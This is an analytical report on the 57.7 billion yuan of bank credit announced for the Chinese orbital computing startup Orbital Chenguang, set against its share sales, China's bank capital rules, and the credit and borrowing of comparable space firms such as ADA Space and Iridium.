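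Some banks have nevertheless found ways to lend to start-ups. CITIC's Beijing branch published its loan contract as part of one such service. The service sets credit limits using a company's patents, research spending, management team and investors, as well as ordinary business records. Orbital Chenguang might score well on its investors. But CITIC designed the service for small firms and expected to serve about a hundred a year, so it is weak evidence that a bank would lend billions on the same basis.

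The 2024 rules allow unsecured loans for fixed assets, including project finance, if the bank explains in its risk assessment why it can control the risk. But for project finance, banks should normally take security over suitable project assets or expected income. Orbital Chenguang could offer several kinds of support, but none would cover every risk.

A guarantor would help most, because the bank could collect from someone with other income. The two most obvious candidates are the Beijing city government and the Astro-future Institute. Article 683 of the Civil Code rules out the city, because it bars government bodies from guaranteeing debts except in some on-lending of foreign loans. It also bars non-profit organizations that serve the public interest, which would rule out the institute if it is one. A guarantee would more likely come from a city-owned company, a corporate shareholder or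 a firm that sells guarantees. Under the fixed-asset measures, a bank can also ask a project's founders to promise to cover any funding shortfall.

Contracts with customers would deal with the risk that nobody buys the computing power. Suppose the company borrows 200 million yuan at 4 percent and repays it over five years in equal annual payments of about 45 million. A customer paying 60 million a year would cover those payments and leave about 15 million for running costs. But the customer would probably pay only while the satellites worked, and the bank would also have to judge whether the customer could afford to pay for five years.

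Insurance could cover part of the technical risk. A launch policy pays if the rocket fails or the satellite does not reach its orbit, and an in-orbit policy covers some later breakdowns. Insurers often renew in-orbit cover year by year, but a loan may last much longer. They also base prices on a design's flight record, and by December 2026 Orbital Chenguang had flown only one test satellite. Ordinary launch and satellite policies would not cover losses caused by a lack of customers.

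The bank could also take a claim on the satellites, as banks already do with aircraft. *信贷业务监管新规对航空金融贷款融资的影响* (朱, 孟 and 晏, 2024) lists loans for advance payments to aircraft makers and for delivery among the types that the new rules cover. If an airline defaults, the lender can take back the aircraft and sell or lease it to another airline. A lender cannot bring back a satellite, so it would need the control codes, ground stations and radio licenses, as well as a buyer for computers that had already aged in orbit. The 2012 Space Protocol to the Cape Town Convention was meant to make claims on space assets easier to enforce, but too few countries have ratified it for it to take effect.

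Shares in the company are easier to pledge, but they would lose most of their value just when the company could not repay. They might still help a lender replace the management or sell the business as a whole. For banks that use their own risk models, annex 7 of the capital rules requires that collateral not be closely tied to the borrower's risk, which counts against both the company's shares and satellites that only it can operate.

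A leasing company couldea buy the satellites and rent them to Orbital Chenguang, which would then need less money at the start. The leasing company would still have to find another user if the rent stopped. 赵 (2024), an analyst at the rating agency Dagong, reported in *金租行业新规解读* that new rules had tightened supervision of which assets financial leasing companies can lease and raised their minimum registered capital from 100 million to 1 billion yuan. The stronger companies may have more capacity to finance satellites, but they will also face closer checks on unusual assets.

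### How much capital a bank needs for a 4.8 billion yuan line

Bank capital consists of shareholders' money, retained profits and some long-term debt that can absorb losses. A bank must fund part of its business with capital so that losses fall on its investors before they reach depositors. It does not lock this money away for each loan.

China's current rules have applied since January 2024. The regulator's *商业银行资本管理办法* (2023) defines the capital ratio as a bank's capital divided by its risk-weighted assets, which count risky loans more heavily than safe ones. The minimum ratio is 8 percent, according to uSMART's *內地發布商業銀行資本管理辦法* (2023), a news summary from a Hong Kong broker. The calculation for an unused credit line is:

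Capital = credit line × conversion factor × risk weight × 8 percent

The conversion factor reflects the chance that the client will borrow. Annex 3 of the capital rules sets it at 10 percent for a loan commitment that the bank can cancel at any time without conditions, and 40 percent for other loan commitments. A cancellable line to a company needs no capital at all if it meets four conditions:

- The bank charges no fee for the commitment.
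- The client has to apply for each drawdown.
- The bank monitors the client, reviews its latest credit position before each drawdown, and has the right to refuse.
- The client counts as a company under the capital rules.

The risk weight depends on the borrower and the loan. It is 100 percent for an ordinary company and 130 percent for a project that is not yet operating. The table shows the average credit line of 4.8 billion yuan at both weights, and the full 57.7 billion yuan at 100 percent.

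| State of the credit line | Conversion factor | 4.8 billion, ordinary company | 4.8 billion, project not yet operating | All 57.7 billion, ordinary company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freely cancellable, meets all four conditions | Exempt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Freely cancellable, does not meet all four | 10% | 38.4 million yuan | 49.9 million yuan | 461.6 million yuan |
| Not freely cancellable | 40% | 153.6 million yuan | 199.7 million yuan | 1.85 billion yuan |
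| Fully drawn | None | 384 million yuan | 499.2 million yuan | 4.62 billion yuan |

The 130 percent weight may be more realistic for a loan to build a data center in orbit. Under annex 2, a bank has to check whether a loan counts as specialized lending, which includes project finance, before it treats the borrower as an ordinary company. A loan to buy satellites that would be repaid from their earnings might instead count as object finance, which has a weight of 100 percent. The Basel Committee, which sets the international standards behind these rules, lists satellites as an example of the assets that object finance pays for. A general loan to a small or medium-sized company has a weight of only 85 percent, so Orbital Chenguang's low revenue could reduce the capital a bank needs for such a loan.

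These figures are minimums under the standard method. Banks also need a buffer of 2.5 percentage points, which raises every figure by almost a third, and the most important banks need more. Several of the largest banks, including Bank of China and Agricultural Bank of China, use their own risk models for many corporate loans, so their figures would differ.

An unused line still costs the bank little. If shareholders expect a return of 10 percent a year, the 38.4 million yuan of capital held against a 4.8 billion yuan line costs 3.84 million yuan a year, or less than 0.1 percent of the line. With the exemption, the capital cost is zero. A letter of intent would normally need no capital either, because it does not commit the bank to lend.

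A bank's freedom to refuse a drawdown makes a credit line less reliable for the company, but it also makes the line cheaper for the bank. CITIC's standard contract has some of the features needed for the exemption, such as a request before each drawdown and a broad right to stop lending. If Orbital Chenguang's banks also charge no fee, its credit lines may qualify.

The bank would also need more capital if the company used its line for guarantees or bills instead of borrowing cash. Under annex 3, the bank must hold as much capital against a guarantee of the company's debts, or a bill the bank has agreed to pay, as against a loan of the same size. It must hold half as much against a guarantee that the company will perform a contract.

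If a freely cancellable line carries the 10 percent factor, the bank's capital requirement for it rises tenfold when the company draws the full amount. The bank also has to fund the loan and could lose the principal. Cheap central bank money for technology lending could reduce the funding cost but not the capital requirement. The bank therefore has much more reason to examine Orbital Chenguang closely when the company asks for money than when the credit line is announced.

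## What company records and a shareholder's filings show about money received

Public records contain much more information about the money investors put into Orbital Chenguang than about any money from banks. By April 2026, investors appear to have agreed to pay about 375 million yuan for new shares. At April's share price, two further sales in May and June would have brought in about 90 million yuan more. The announced bank credit is about 124 times these amounts combined.

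Most of these figures come from filings by Shunho (顺灏股份). As a listed company, Shunho has to publish the details when it invests alongside related parties, such as a partnership it shares an executive with.

### What Shunho paid for its stake

In January 2026, Shunho's board approved the purchase of new shares in Orbital Chenguang for 74,980,370.16 yuan and expected Shunho to own 28.68 percent of the company afterwards. Before the parties signed, a related partnership called Chunchen Xingji (椿辰星迹) agreed to invest another 20 million yuan, which left Shunho with 27.8174 percent. These terms are in Shanghai Shunhao New Materials Technology's *Progress Announcement on Capital Increase and Related Transactions* (2026), a machine translation of a Shunho filing. An automatic summary above the translation wrongly calls Orbital Chenguang a subsidiary. If it were one, its bank loans would appear on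 Shunho's balance sheet.

The filing also provides enough information to calculate the company's value. Chunchen Xingji paid 20 million yuan for 239,130.43 yuan of registered capital, which works much like a count of shares. At that price, 83.64 yuan for each yuan of registered capital, the whole company was worth about 570 million yuan before the January investment and 665 million after it.

Shunho already owned shares by then. After January it held 2,211,721.82 yuan of registered capital in total. The 75 million yuan would have bought about 896,500 of this, leaving about 1,315,200 from an earlier purchase. At the same price of 83.64 yuan each, the earlier shares would have cost almost exactly 110 million yuan. Such a round figure is unlikely to be a coincidence, so Shunho probably paid about 185 million yuan in all.

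Shunho told investors in September 2026 that it had used its own funds for these purchases, according to its record of an online question session.

### The April share sale

Orbital Chenguang did not disclose how much its April share sale raised, but Shunho (顺灏股份) had reported on 4 April, sixteen days before the announcement, that ten investors had signed an agreement to buy new shares in Orbital Chenguang for 170 million yuan. Shunho's notice does not use the name Pre-A1 or identify most of the buyers, but it probably describes the same sale, because the timing fits and later changes in registered capital make a second sale of this size unlikely.

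Only 1,351,644.87 yuan of the money counted as registered capital, so that figure alone leaves out more than 99 percent of the sale. The other 168.65 million yuan went into the capital reserve, an account for what investors pay above the nominal value of their shares.

The April investors paid 125.77 yuan for each yuan of registered capital, about 50 percent more than the January price. This valued the company at 1 billion yuan before the sale and 1.17 billion after it. The twelve banks' credit of 57.7 billion yuan was about 49 times the valuation after the sale, and the average credit line of 4.8 billion yuan was about four times that valuation.

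That ratio matters to a lender because shareholders bear losses first. If a company worth 1.17 billion yuan borrowed 57.7 billion and spent it on satellites, a 2 percent fall in the value of its assets would wipe out the shareholders' stake, and the banks would bear any further losses.

The table shows who owned the company after the April sale. The June column is an estimate based on the company's registered capital and the assumption that the earlier shareholders neither bought nor sold shares.

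| Shareholder | After April sale | After June sale (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Xingkong Chuangxin (星空创新) | 25.8% | 24.0% |
| Shunho | 23.8% | 22.1% |
| Xinggui Chuanghe (星轨创合) | 21.5% | 20.0% |
| Xingyan Chuanghe (星研创合) | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Chunchen Xingji, related to Shunho | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| Lenovo venture fund | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Chunchen Guangji (椿辰光迹), related to Shunho | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Nine other April investors | 12.4% | 11.5% |
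| May investors | – | 2.4% |
| June investors | – | 4.8% |

Shunho gave up its right to buy shares in April, but the related partnership Chunchen Guangji invested 25 million yuan. Three other shareholders, Xingkong, Xinggui and Xingyan, joined the two founders in guaranteeing the company's promises to the new investors. Those three shareholders together held almost 54 percent after April and, on the estimate above, just under half after June.

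The Astro-future Institute controls the company and holds its stake indirectly. If the institute's legal nature or indirect holding became an obstacle to a stock market listing, the agreement would also require the company and the guarantors to get the institute to fix the problem or sell its stake. A bank that made a ten-year loan because of the institute's ties to the city might therefore see the institute sell its stake before the loan was repaid.

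#### Whether the 170 million yuan arrived

A signed agreement does not prove that the investors paid. They had to pay in full within ten working days of a payment notice, which the company could send once it had the necessary approvals and nothing seriously threatened the deal. The company then had ten days to submit the papers for registering the new capital. If it missed the registration deadline, the investors could cancel and get their money back within two working days.

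The company registered the new capital. The April sale was due to raise registered capital from about 7.95 million to 9.30 million yuan, and by June the figure was about 9.54 million. The money very probably arrived, since under the agreement payment comes before registration. The register alone is not proof, because Chinese companies can record capital that shareholders have promised but not yet paid.

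#### What the money could be used for

Orbital Chenguang can spend the 170 million yuan on research, production, equipment and expanding its business. It cannot use the money to repay its own or its shareholders' debts unless every shareholder agrees, so a bank could not count on this cash to repay a loan.

The money could still help the company borrow by covering the shareholders' share of a project's cost. If that share were 20 percent, 170 million yuan would support 680 million yuan in loans, a little over 1 percent of the announced credit. The actual amount would be lower because the company also has to pay for staff and research.

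The agreement lets investors sell their shares to anyone without the other shareholders' consent. A bank that was reassured by a well-known investor's stake would need its own agreement requiring that investor to keep its shares.

### The May and June rounds

上海证券报 reported that four Beijing funds invested at the end of May. They were the city's artificial intelligence fund, its fund for commercial space and the low-altitude economy (drones and other low-flying aircraft), a venture fund of the Capital Science and Technology Development Group, and a Zhongguancun Science City fund that helps turn research into products. Others invested in June, including Baidu's venture arm, 工融顺禧 (Gongrong Shunxi), 建信北京 (Jianxin Beijing) and Addor Capital (毅达资本).

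No amount was published for either sale, but the company register gives some indication of their size. Registered capital was about 9.30 million yuan after the April sale and about 9.54 million before the June one. If the May sale accounts for the whole difference, the Beijing funds bought about 2.5 percent of the company. Registered capital rose to about 10.02 million yuan with the June sale, according to 金融界, so the June investors bought about 4.8 percent.

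| Share sale | Buyers | New registered capital | Money raised | Company's value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 | Shunho | About 1.32 million yuan | About 110 million yuan, inferred | About 570 million yuan |
| January 2026 | Shunho and Chunchen Xingji | About 1.14 million yuan | 95 million yuan | About 665 million yuan |
| April 2026 | Ten investors | 1.35 million yuan | 170 million yuan | 1.17 billion yuan |
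| May 2026 | Four Beijing funds | About 0.24 million yuan | About 30 million yuan at April's price | About 1.2 billion yuan at April's price |
| June 2026 | Baidu's venture arm and others | About 0.48 million yuan | About 60 million yuan at April's price | About 1.26 billion yuan at April's price |

The figures in the last two rows could be too low. The share price rose by half between January and April, and the June investors may have paid an even higher price. If they paid twice April's price, they put in about 120 million yuan instead of 60 million. The table also leaves out whatever the founders, the Lenovo fund and Chunchen Xingji paid for the company's earliest shares.

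The press made the fundraising sound larger than these figures suggest. 上海证券报 called both the pace and the amounts rare in the industry, but its article gives no amount for any of the share sales. 投中网 pointed to three announced rounds in half a year, with backing from state, industrial and policy funds. The pace was fast, and January's investment would make it four rounds. But the three announced rounds sold about a fifth of the company for perhaps 260 million yuan in total.

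The share sales in the table appear to have raised about 465 million yuan. If shareholders had to cover 20 percent of the cost of satellite projects, that money would support about 1.9 billion yuan in loans, even if the company had kept all of it for those projects. Orbital Chenguang would need about 31 times as much shareholders' money to use all 57.7 billion yuan of the credit announced in April on such projects.

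### Investors with links to two other banks

Two of the June investors are probably linked to large state-owned banks, judging by their names. ICBC's investment arm often uses 工融 in the names of its funds, and China Construction Bank uses 建信 for its trust, fund and investment businesses. 建信北京 is probably the short name of a Beijing fund manager that belongs to China Construction Bank's trust company. The articles on the June round do not say who owns either investor, so the links are unconfirmed.

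One of the April investors, 中信建投投资, belongs to the brokerage China Securities. The brokerage's Chinese name begins with the same two characters as CITIC Bank's, but its largest shareholder in recent years has been a finance group owned by the city of Beijing. The April investment is not evidence that CITIC Bank, one of the twelve lenders, put money into Orbital Chenguang.

The evidence for the ICBC-linked fund is stronger than for 建信北京. 金融界 lists the ICBC-linked fund by its full name, 北京工融顺禧股权投资基金, among the new shareholders on the company register. The list does not include 建信北京, but it is incomplete.

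If the links are right, the only publicly traceable bank-related money came from affiliates of two banks outside the twelve that offered credit, and it paid for shares. Chinese commercial banks generally cannot buy shares in ordinary companies directly, so they invest through separate businesses and funds. Such funds may also hold money from other investors.

These purchases are not evidence that either bank would lend to the company. A fund that buys shares can accept more risk than a lender, and its managers do not decide on the bank's loans. At most, the two banking groups would know more about the company through the investment if it later applied for credit.

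### Where a bank loan would show up

The clearest evidence that Orbital Chenguang had drawn on the credit would be a bank loan on its balance sheet. Chinese companies have to file an annual report with the market regulator by 30 June of the following year, so the company's report for 2026 is not due until June 2027. It can choose not to make its total assets, debts and revenue public.

Shunho's accounts are another possible source, but a loan to Orbital Chenguang would be easy to miss in them. A company that owns between 20 and 50 percent of another usually records its share of the other company's profits and losses. If Orbital Chenguang lost 30 million yuan in a year, Shunho would record a loss of about 6.6 million. But a loan does not change the startup's net worth, so a drawdown would not immediately change the value of Shunho's investment in its books.

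Chinese accounting standards require a listed company to include, in the notes to its accounts, summary figures for each associate (a company it can influence but not control) that it considers important. These figures include assets, liabilities, revenue and profit. A long-term bank loan would increase the associate's non-current liabilities, which are debts due in more than a year. A long lease or a government grant tied to future work could also increase them, so an increase would not prove that a bank had lent money.

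Many of Shunho's reports also cover periods before the credit announcement. Its notice of 14 January 2026 on the purchase of new shares came three months before the announcement, and its 2025 annual report describes the position at the end of December 2025. The half-year report is the first that could reflect a loan under the new credit lines, but its period ends on 30 June, only ten weeks after the announcement. Third-quarter reports in China are short and normally leave out the notes on associates. The 2026 annual report, due by the end of April 2027, will be the first to cover most of a year after the announcement.

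Shunho's April and December notices contain no balance sheet or income statement for Orbital Chenguang, so they do not show its total assets, debts, revenue or the size of its losses.

顺灏股份's *2026年半年度非经营性资金占用及其他关联资金往来情况汇总表* (2026), from August, lists what subsidiaries and other related companies owed Shunho on 30 June, a total of about 312 million yuan. The list includes companies in which Shunho holds only a minority stake, but Orbital Chenguang is not on it, so Shunho had probably not lent the startup money to cover its costs until a bank loan arrived. The list covers only debts to Shunho, so it cannot show whether Orbital Chenguang owed anything to a bank.

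A guarantee from Shunho would be easier to find than a loan, because companies listed in Shenzhen must disclose guarantees they give for others. None of the Shunho documents discussed here mentions a guarantee for Orbital Chenguang.

Secured loans can also appear in public registers. A bank that took a claim on the company's equipment or customer payments would normally record it in a national register run by the central bank's credit reference center, where anyone can search under the borrower's name. A pledge of Orbital Chenguang's shares would be recorded in the company register. An unsecured loan would not appear in either register.

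### Shunho's warnings to its own investors

At the September question session, an investor said the project was at an extremely early stage and expected it to take five to ten years to become a commercial business. Shunho did not confirm or dispute that estimate. It said it was confident in Orbital Chenguang's prospects and was monitoring the investment, and it referred the investor to its January notice for the risks. When asked about the launch date of the second satellite, Shunho pointed to the startup's website and social media account.

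Shunho gave a much fuller warning on the evening of 30 November, in a notice dated the next day. Its shares had outperformed the market by more than 20 percentage points over three trading days, so it had to publish a statement. Shunho warned that Orbital Chenguang had not yet made a profit, that commercial use could take a long time, and that results might fall short of expectations. The startup's first satellite had begun offering test services to universities, research institutes and companies, but income would depend on orders and the satellite's performance. Shunho also listed unsolved technical problems, including cooling, power supply, component reliability and limited bandwidth.

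Companies often use cautious language in such notices, partly to protect themselves if the share price falls. Shunho had added reason for caution because its shares were trading at about 167 times its annual earnings, compared with about 21 for the paper industry. But Orbital Chenguang's lack of profit is a fact, and it matters to banks because a company without profits has to repay a loan from new investment, further borrowing or income it has yet to earn.

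The notice also provides some evidence against a very large loan. Shunho discussed several recent events that could explain investors' interest, including a Beijing conference on space data centers and US approval for SpaceX to deploy up to a million satellites for the same purpose, but did not mention the banks or their credit. Chinese disclosure rules require a listed company to report events at a business it partly owns if they could strongly affect its own share price, and Shunho's board stated that it knew of no such undisclosed information. A loan of several billion yuan to Orbital Chenguang might well have required disclosure, though one of 50 million probably would not have.

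Shunho added that the startup would have no direct effect on it in the short term and had little influence on its results. That would be hard to reconcile with heavy borrowing. If Orbital Chenguang had drawn 10 billion yuan at 3 percent, it would owe 300 million yuan in interest a year, and Shunho's share would be about 66 million. Accounting rules might delay the effect, because a company can add interest to the recorded cost of satellites while it is building them. With a loan of 100 million yuan at the same rate, Shunho's share would be only about 660,000 yuan a year, too little for its investors to notice.

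## What comparable credit announcements reveal

Orbital Chenguang has not published its debts or the terms of its credit, but some similar companies have disclosed more. Where a Chinese company gave both a headline total and a firmer figure, the firmer figure was less than a third of the total. ADA Space, a Chinese satellite maker with detailed public accounts, owed its banks 362.5 million yuan in March 2026, less than 1 percent of the credit announced for Orbital Chenguang a month later.

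### The Space String agreements

The closest match is the September 2026 deal in which Agricultural Bank of China and ICBC each offered 5 billion yuan but set a first tranche of only 500 million. The credit is for Space String (太空之弦), a constellation of more than a thousand computing satellites planned by Diwei'er (地卫二) of Hangzhou and Dongfang Xinglian (东方星链) of Shandong.

Hu's wording suggests that Agricultural Bank signed with Diwei'er and ICBC with Dongfang Xinglian. If so, each company has one 5 billion yuan credit line from a single bank. Orbital Chenguang announced more than eleven times that amount.

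Agricultural Bank's September agreement with Diwei'er is the best available guide to how one of Orbital Chenguang's twelve banks treats a company that plans to put computers in orbit. Diwei'er had a stronger record than Orbital Chenguang did in April. It was the first private Chinese company to deliver a satellite and its ground system to a foreign customer, and it had worked on Oman's first AI satellite. Agricultural Bank would start with 500 million yuan for Diwei'er, so it probably would not have started with much more for Orbital Chenguang, which had nothing in orbit, unless someone else took on the risk.

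The size of the Space String credit does not seem to come from a budget for the satellites. Dongfang Xinglian is responsible for overall design and operation, and Diwei'er for AI and foreign markets, yet both received the same round sum. Ten billion yuan spread over a thousand satellites is 10 million each. Xu Guoguang, chief designer of the Gravity-1 rocket, told Hu that launches on mainstream Chinese rockets cost about 40,000 yuan per kilogram to a common orbit 500 kilometers up. At that price, launching a 250-kilogram satellite would use the entire 10 million yuan, leaving no money to build it.

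The first tranches fit the companies' immediate plans better. Song Bingchen, a co-founder of Dongfang Xinglian, said they would test single satellites before linking several together, and aimed to add computing power to Earth-observation satellites over the next two to three years. They hope to have the technology working by 2030. A bank that releases credit in stages can wait for the results of one step before it funds the next.

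If Orbital Chenguang's banks had also set their first tranches at a tenth of the announced credit, those tranches would total about 5.8 billion yuan. Even that would be about three times the borrowing that the company's share sales could support if shareholders had to pay 20 percent of each project's cost.

The first tranche may not have been drawn yet, since 胡 did not report that either bank had paid out any money. 胡 gave no interest rate, repayment period or security, but called the 10 billion yuan an unusually large amount of financial support for the industry. Orbital Chenguang had announced almost six times as much five months earlier, so 胡 either overlooked that figure or did not consider it comparable.

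### What ADA Space has borrowed

ADA Space (国星宇航), based in Chengdu, builds satellites and sells services that use satellite data. In May 2025 it launched twelve satellites that form a small computing constellation. It is applying to list in Hong Kong, so it has had to publish audited accounts, which show what banks have actually lent to a company in this business.

| Million yuan | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
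|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 507.5 | 553.5 | 702.7 |
| Net loss | 139.3 | 177.2 | 255.9 |
| Bank loans taken out | 65.0 | 302.3 | 130.0 |
| Bank loans repaid | 30.9 | 65.0 | 147.4 |
| Money from shareholders | 492.0 | 537.5 | 225.0 |
| Debt to banks at year end | 75.0 | 312.6 | 295.1 |
| Average interest rate | 3.30% | 3.42% | 3.22% |

The accounts support one part of Orbital Chenguang's story. Chinese banks lend to unprofitable space companies at low interest rates. ADA Space's losses grew every year, but its average interest rate stayed below 3.5 percent. Most of its bank loans were unsecured, and at the end of each year it had pledged none of its property, plant or equipment.

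The amounts, however, are far smaller than those in the April announcement. At the end of March 2026, ADA Space had 516.1 million yuan of unused bank credit and 362.5 million yuan of debt, or about 879 million yuan in total. Orbital Chenguang's announced credit is 66 times that, although ADA Space had been selling satellites for years and had signed orders worth 1.23 billion yuan.

At ADA Space's average interest rate for 2025, annual interest on 57.7 billion yuan of debt would be about 1.86 billion yuan, more than two and a half times the company's revenue. In 2025, the company paid about 10 million yuan in bank interest, more than the 8.2 million yuan of cash its operations brought in.

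#### An office building and short-term loans

ADA Space's largest known bank loan was for an office building. In November 2024 the company agreed to borrow 192.3 million yuan from a Chengdu branch of China Construction Bank to buy its headquarters. The loan runs for seven years, until December 2031. ADA Space recorded the finished building at about 365 million yuan, so the loan covered a little over half the cost. The bank could value the building easily, and another business could use it.

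The building loan probably accounts for all of ADA Space's long-term bank debt, since the debt due in more than a year has fallen by almost exactly the amount repaid on the loan each year. In spring 2026 the company still owed 164.8 million yuan on the loan, about 45 percent of its bank debt. The rest, close to 200 million yuan, was due within twelve months.

ADA Space can manage with short-term loans because it sells the satellites it builds and collects part of the price in advance. By March 2026 it held 221 million yuan in advance payments, three times as much as at the end of 2025. Orbital Chenguang plans to run data centers and sell computing power, so it would have to pay for its satellites long before customers paid for the service.

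ADA Space has also used bank credit without borrowing cash. At the end of 2025 it owed 98.7 million yuan on bills, which are written promises to pay suppliers on a later date. To get banks to guarantee such bills, it had to deposit 45.1 million yuan with them, almost half the bills' value. If part of Orbital Chenguang's credit is for such bills, the company might have to deposit a lot of its own cash before using that credit.

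#### Who paid for ADA Space's growth

Between 2023 and 2025, ADA Space raised about six times as much from investors as it added in bank debt. Its bank debt rose by about 254 million yuan after repayments, while shareholders put in 1.25 billion yuan and outside investors put 249 million yuan into its subsidiaries.

The gap widened in April 2026, when ADA Space completed a share sale that raised 3.55 billion yuan and valued the company at 11.55 billion. The sale raised almost ten times the company's total bank debt. ADA Space plans to use some of the money from its Hong Kong listing to repay the building loan and other borrowing.

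ADA Space's bank credit, used and unused, equaled about 8 percent of the company's value after the April sale, while Orbital Chenguang's equaled about 4,900 percent of its own value. Cheap loans and government support can explain why a bank would be generous to a space company, but ADA Space's banks set much lower limits even though it also works in a favored industry.

#### Satellites as security

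ADA Space's accounts listed no satellites among its long-term assets at the end of 2024 or 2025. At the end of 2023 they had listed one, which had cost about 16 million yuan. That satellite left orbit in 2024, and the company wrote off its remaining value of about 10 million yuan. A bank that had taken the satellite as security would have lost its collateral.

In January 2026, ADA Space lost two experimental satellites when a new type of rocket failed on its first flight. The satellites had cost about 8.4 million yuan. ADA Space expected to recover nothing, because insurers generally do not cover a rocket's first flight and launch companies generally do not compensate customers for a failure. One of the satellites was due to go to a customer, and ADA Space agreed to build that customer a replacement at a cost of about 2.4 million yuan.

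The loss was small because the satellites were cheap and the launch cost only about 200,000 yuan. A similar failure with expensive computers on board would be much more serious. Orbital Chenguang expects launches to become cheaper, which depends on new rockets. A lender that insisted on insurance would have to keep the company's satellites off those rockets until the rockets had built up a track record.

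#### State customers and slow payment

ADA Space's experience suggests that government bodies and state-owned companies can leave a borrower short of cash, even though they rarely fail and their contracts might reassure a bank. At the end of 2025, ADA Space's customers owed it 787 million yuan, more than a year's revenue. State-owned customers and projects led by state-owned companies accounted for three-quarters of that sum. ADA Space blames the payment delays on their budget cycles and many layers of approval.

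About 284 million yuan of the money customers owed ADA Space was more than two years old, and the company had set aside 157 million yuan in case customers didn't pay. A company with customers like these would find it hard to make loan repayments every six months. ADA Space could wait for its customers to pay because its shareholders kept putting in money. Some of Orbital Chenguang's early customers may pay just as slowly.

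### Two ways to arrive at a total

ADA Space already borrows, and its figure for unused credit comes from its accounts. Other companies publish credit totals before they have borrowed anything, and the meaning of a total depends on how they reached it.

The chip company 炬芯科技 based its credit ceiling of 1 billion yuan on its own needs. Under its notice, the company can reuse credit after repaying it and move the limit from one bank to another. If a bank withdrew its share, the company could therefore ask another bank for the same amount without changing the total.

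Orbital Chenguang's 57.7 billion yuan is more likely to be the sum of what twelve banks wrote in their agreements and letters than a ceiling set by its board. Boards normally pick a round number, such as 1 billion yuan or the 50 billion that Range Intelligent planned to seek. A sum of bank offers can grow as more banks sign, even if the company's need for money stays the same.

The figures from Xingyun Technology (行云科技) fall between these two types. The company had signed contracts for 31 percent of the credit it had applied for. The other 69 percent may include applications that banks had turned down and others they were still reviewing, so the signed share could rise later.

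The signed total that 金融界 reported combines "financing" contracts with "credit" contracts, which may only set another borrowing limit, so even this total doesn't measure cash received. The company presented its applications and contracts to investors as a sign of ample access to money.

Orbital Chenguang's 57.7 billion yuan is probably firmer than the total Xingyun had applied for, but less firm than the total in Xingyun's signed contracts. Banks had at least responded to Orbital Chenguang, whereas Xingyun's applications include requests that no bank had yet accepted. But any letters of intent in Orbital Chenguang's total would not count as signed financing or credit contracts.

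A large credit announcement can also look less unusual when compared with a company's income. The credit lines that the carmaker FAW arranged in 2018, for example, were a little over twice its annual sales at the time. The 57.7 billion yuan for Orbital Chenguang is 82 times ADA Space's 2025 revenue and about 1.7 times the combined satellite revenue that year of all of China's roughly 400 private space companies.

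### Constellations that are further along

Caixin linked the growth in bank credit for space companies to the July 2026 launch that brought the Qianfan internet constellation to 218 satellites. Qianfan is much smaller than its American rival Starlink, which has more than 10,000, but a bank can check whether Qianfan's satellites work and how quickly new ones are reaching orbit.

Qianfan's operator also sold about 6.7 billion yuan of shares in 2024, the year its first regular satellites launched. That is more than fourteen times the equity Orbital Chenguang appears to have raised by June 2026. Banks that lend to Qianfan therefore have far more shareholders' money to absorb losses before the banks lose anything.

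The American satellite phone company Iridium used bank loans to pay for most of the constellation that replaced its aging network. It signed a $1.8 billion loan facility with nine banks in October 2010 and had borrowed the full announced amount by the end of 2017.

Iridium had several advantages that Orbital Chenguang lacks. It already ran a network with more than 400,000 customers and had revenue of about $350 million in 2010, about a fifth of its loan facility. It had also chosen a manufacturer, the French-Italian company Thales Alenia Space, and agreed on a price for 81 satellites, so the banks knew what the money would buy.

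The banks also carried little of the risk. Coface, which then handled export credit insurance for the French government, covered 95 percent of the loan because the deal supported French industry. The banks took security over Iridium's assets as well. If Iridium had repaid none of the $1.8 billion and those assets had proved worthless, the banks would have lost about $90 million between them.

Iridium could borrow only as the manufacturer billed it. The loan covered 85 percent of each bill and Iridium paid the rest, so the borrowing was spread over the years it took to build the satellites. If Orbital Chenguang had a similar agreement, little borrowing by December 2026 would be normal, and the important evidence would be the guarantee, the supplier's contract and the payment schedule. The company has announced none of these for its 57.7 billion yuan in credit.

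### The cases side by side

The table separates credit a company announced or sought from money it borrowed. ADA Space did not announce a credit total of this kind, so its figure in the first column is the sum of its debt and unused credit.

| Company or project | Headline or total credit | Contracted or released first | Borrowed | Security or guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbital Chenguang, April 2026 | 57.7 billion yuan | Agreements or letters of intent; split unknown | None reported | None reported |
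| Space String, September 2026 | 10 billion yuan | Two strategic agreements, with first tranches of 1 billion in total | None reported | None reported |
| Xingyun Technology, October 2026 | 21.544 billion yuan applied for | 6.689 billion yuan in signed contracts | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| 炬芯科技, June 2026 | Up to 1 billion yuan | Subject to the banks' approval | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
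| ADA Space, March 2026 | About 879 million yuan | About 879 million yuan | 362.5 million yuan | Mostly unsecured |
| Iridium, 2010 | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion by the end of 2017 | 95 percent state-backed cover and the company's assets |

These ratios give such different estimates of how much Orbital Chenguang will borrow that none of them is a sound forecast.

| Ratio | Result for Orbital Chenguang |
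|---|---|
| Iridium's borrowing as a share of its facility, 100 percent | 57.7 billion yuan |
| ADA Space's borrowing as a share of its total credit, 41 percent | 23.8 billion yuan |
| Xingyun's signed contracts as a share of its applications, 31 percent | 17.9 billion yuan |
| Space String's first tranches as a share of its credit, 10 percent | 5.8 billion yuan |
| ADA Space's bank debt as a share of its shareholders' equity, 19 percent | About 87 million yuan |

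The last result, which uses the roughly 465 million yuan that Orbital Chenguang appears to have raised by June, is less than 1/600 of the first. Much of the difference arises because the ratios measure different things. Xingyun's ratio measures how many of its requests had become contracts, and the Space String ratio measures how much credit the banks would release first. Neither company has disclosed how much it borrowed.

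The credit totals behind the ratios also differ in quality. ADA Space's banks had set limits for a company with years of revenue and audited accounts. Some of Orbital Chenguang's banks may only have said that they would consider a loan. Applying ADA Space's 41 percent to those banks' letters would assume that they had already done the same checks.

ADA Space may also have used little of its credit by choice. At the end of March 2026, it held 1.78 billion yuan in cash after its latest share sale, so it had little reason to pay interest on more loans. Orbital Chenguang has much less equity and might want to borrow a larger share of its credit, but banks are usually less willing to lend to a company with less equity.

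A ratio calculated a few months after signing could also make a sound agreement look empty. Iridium took about seven years to borrow its full amount, and the Space String agreements were only about ten weeks old in early December 2026.

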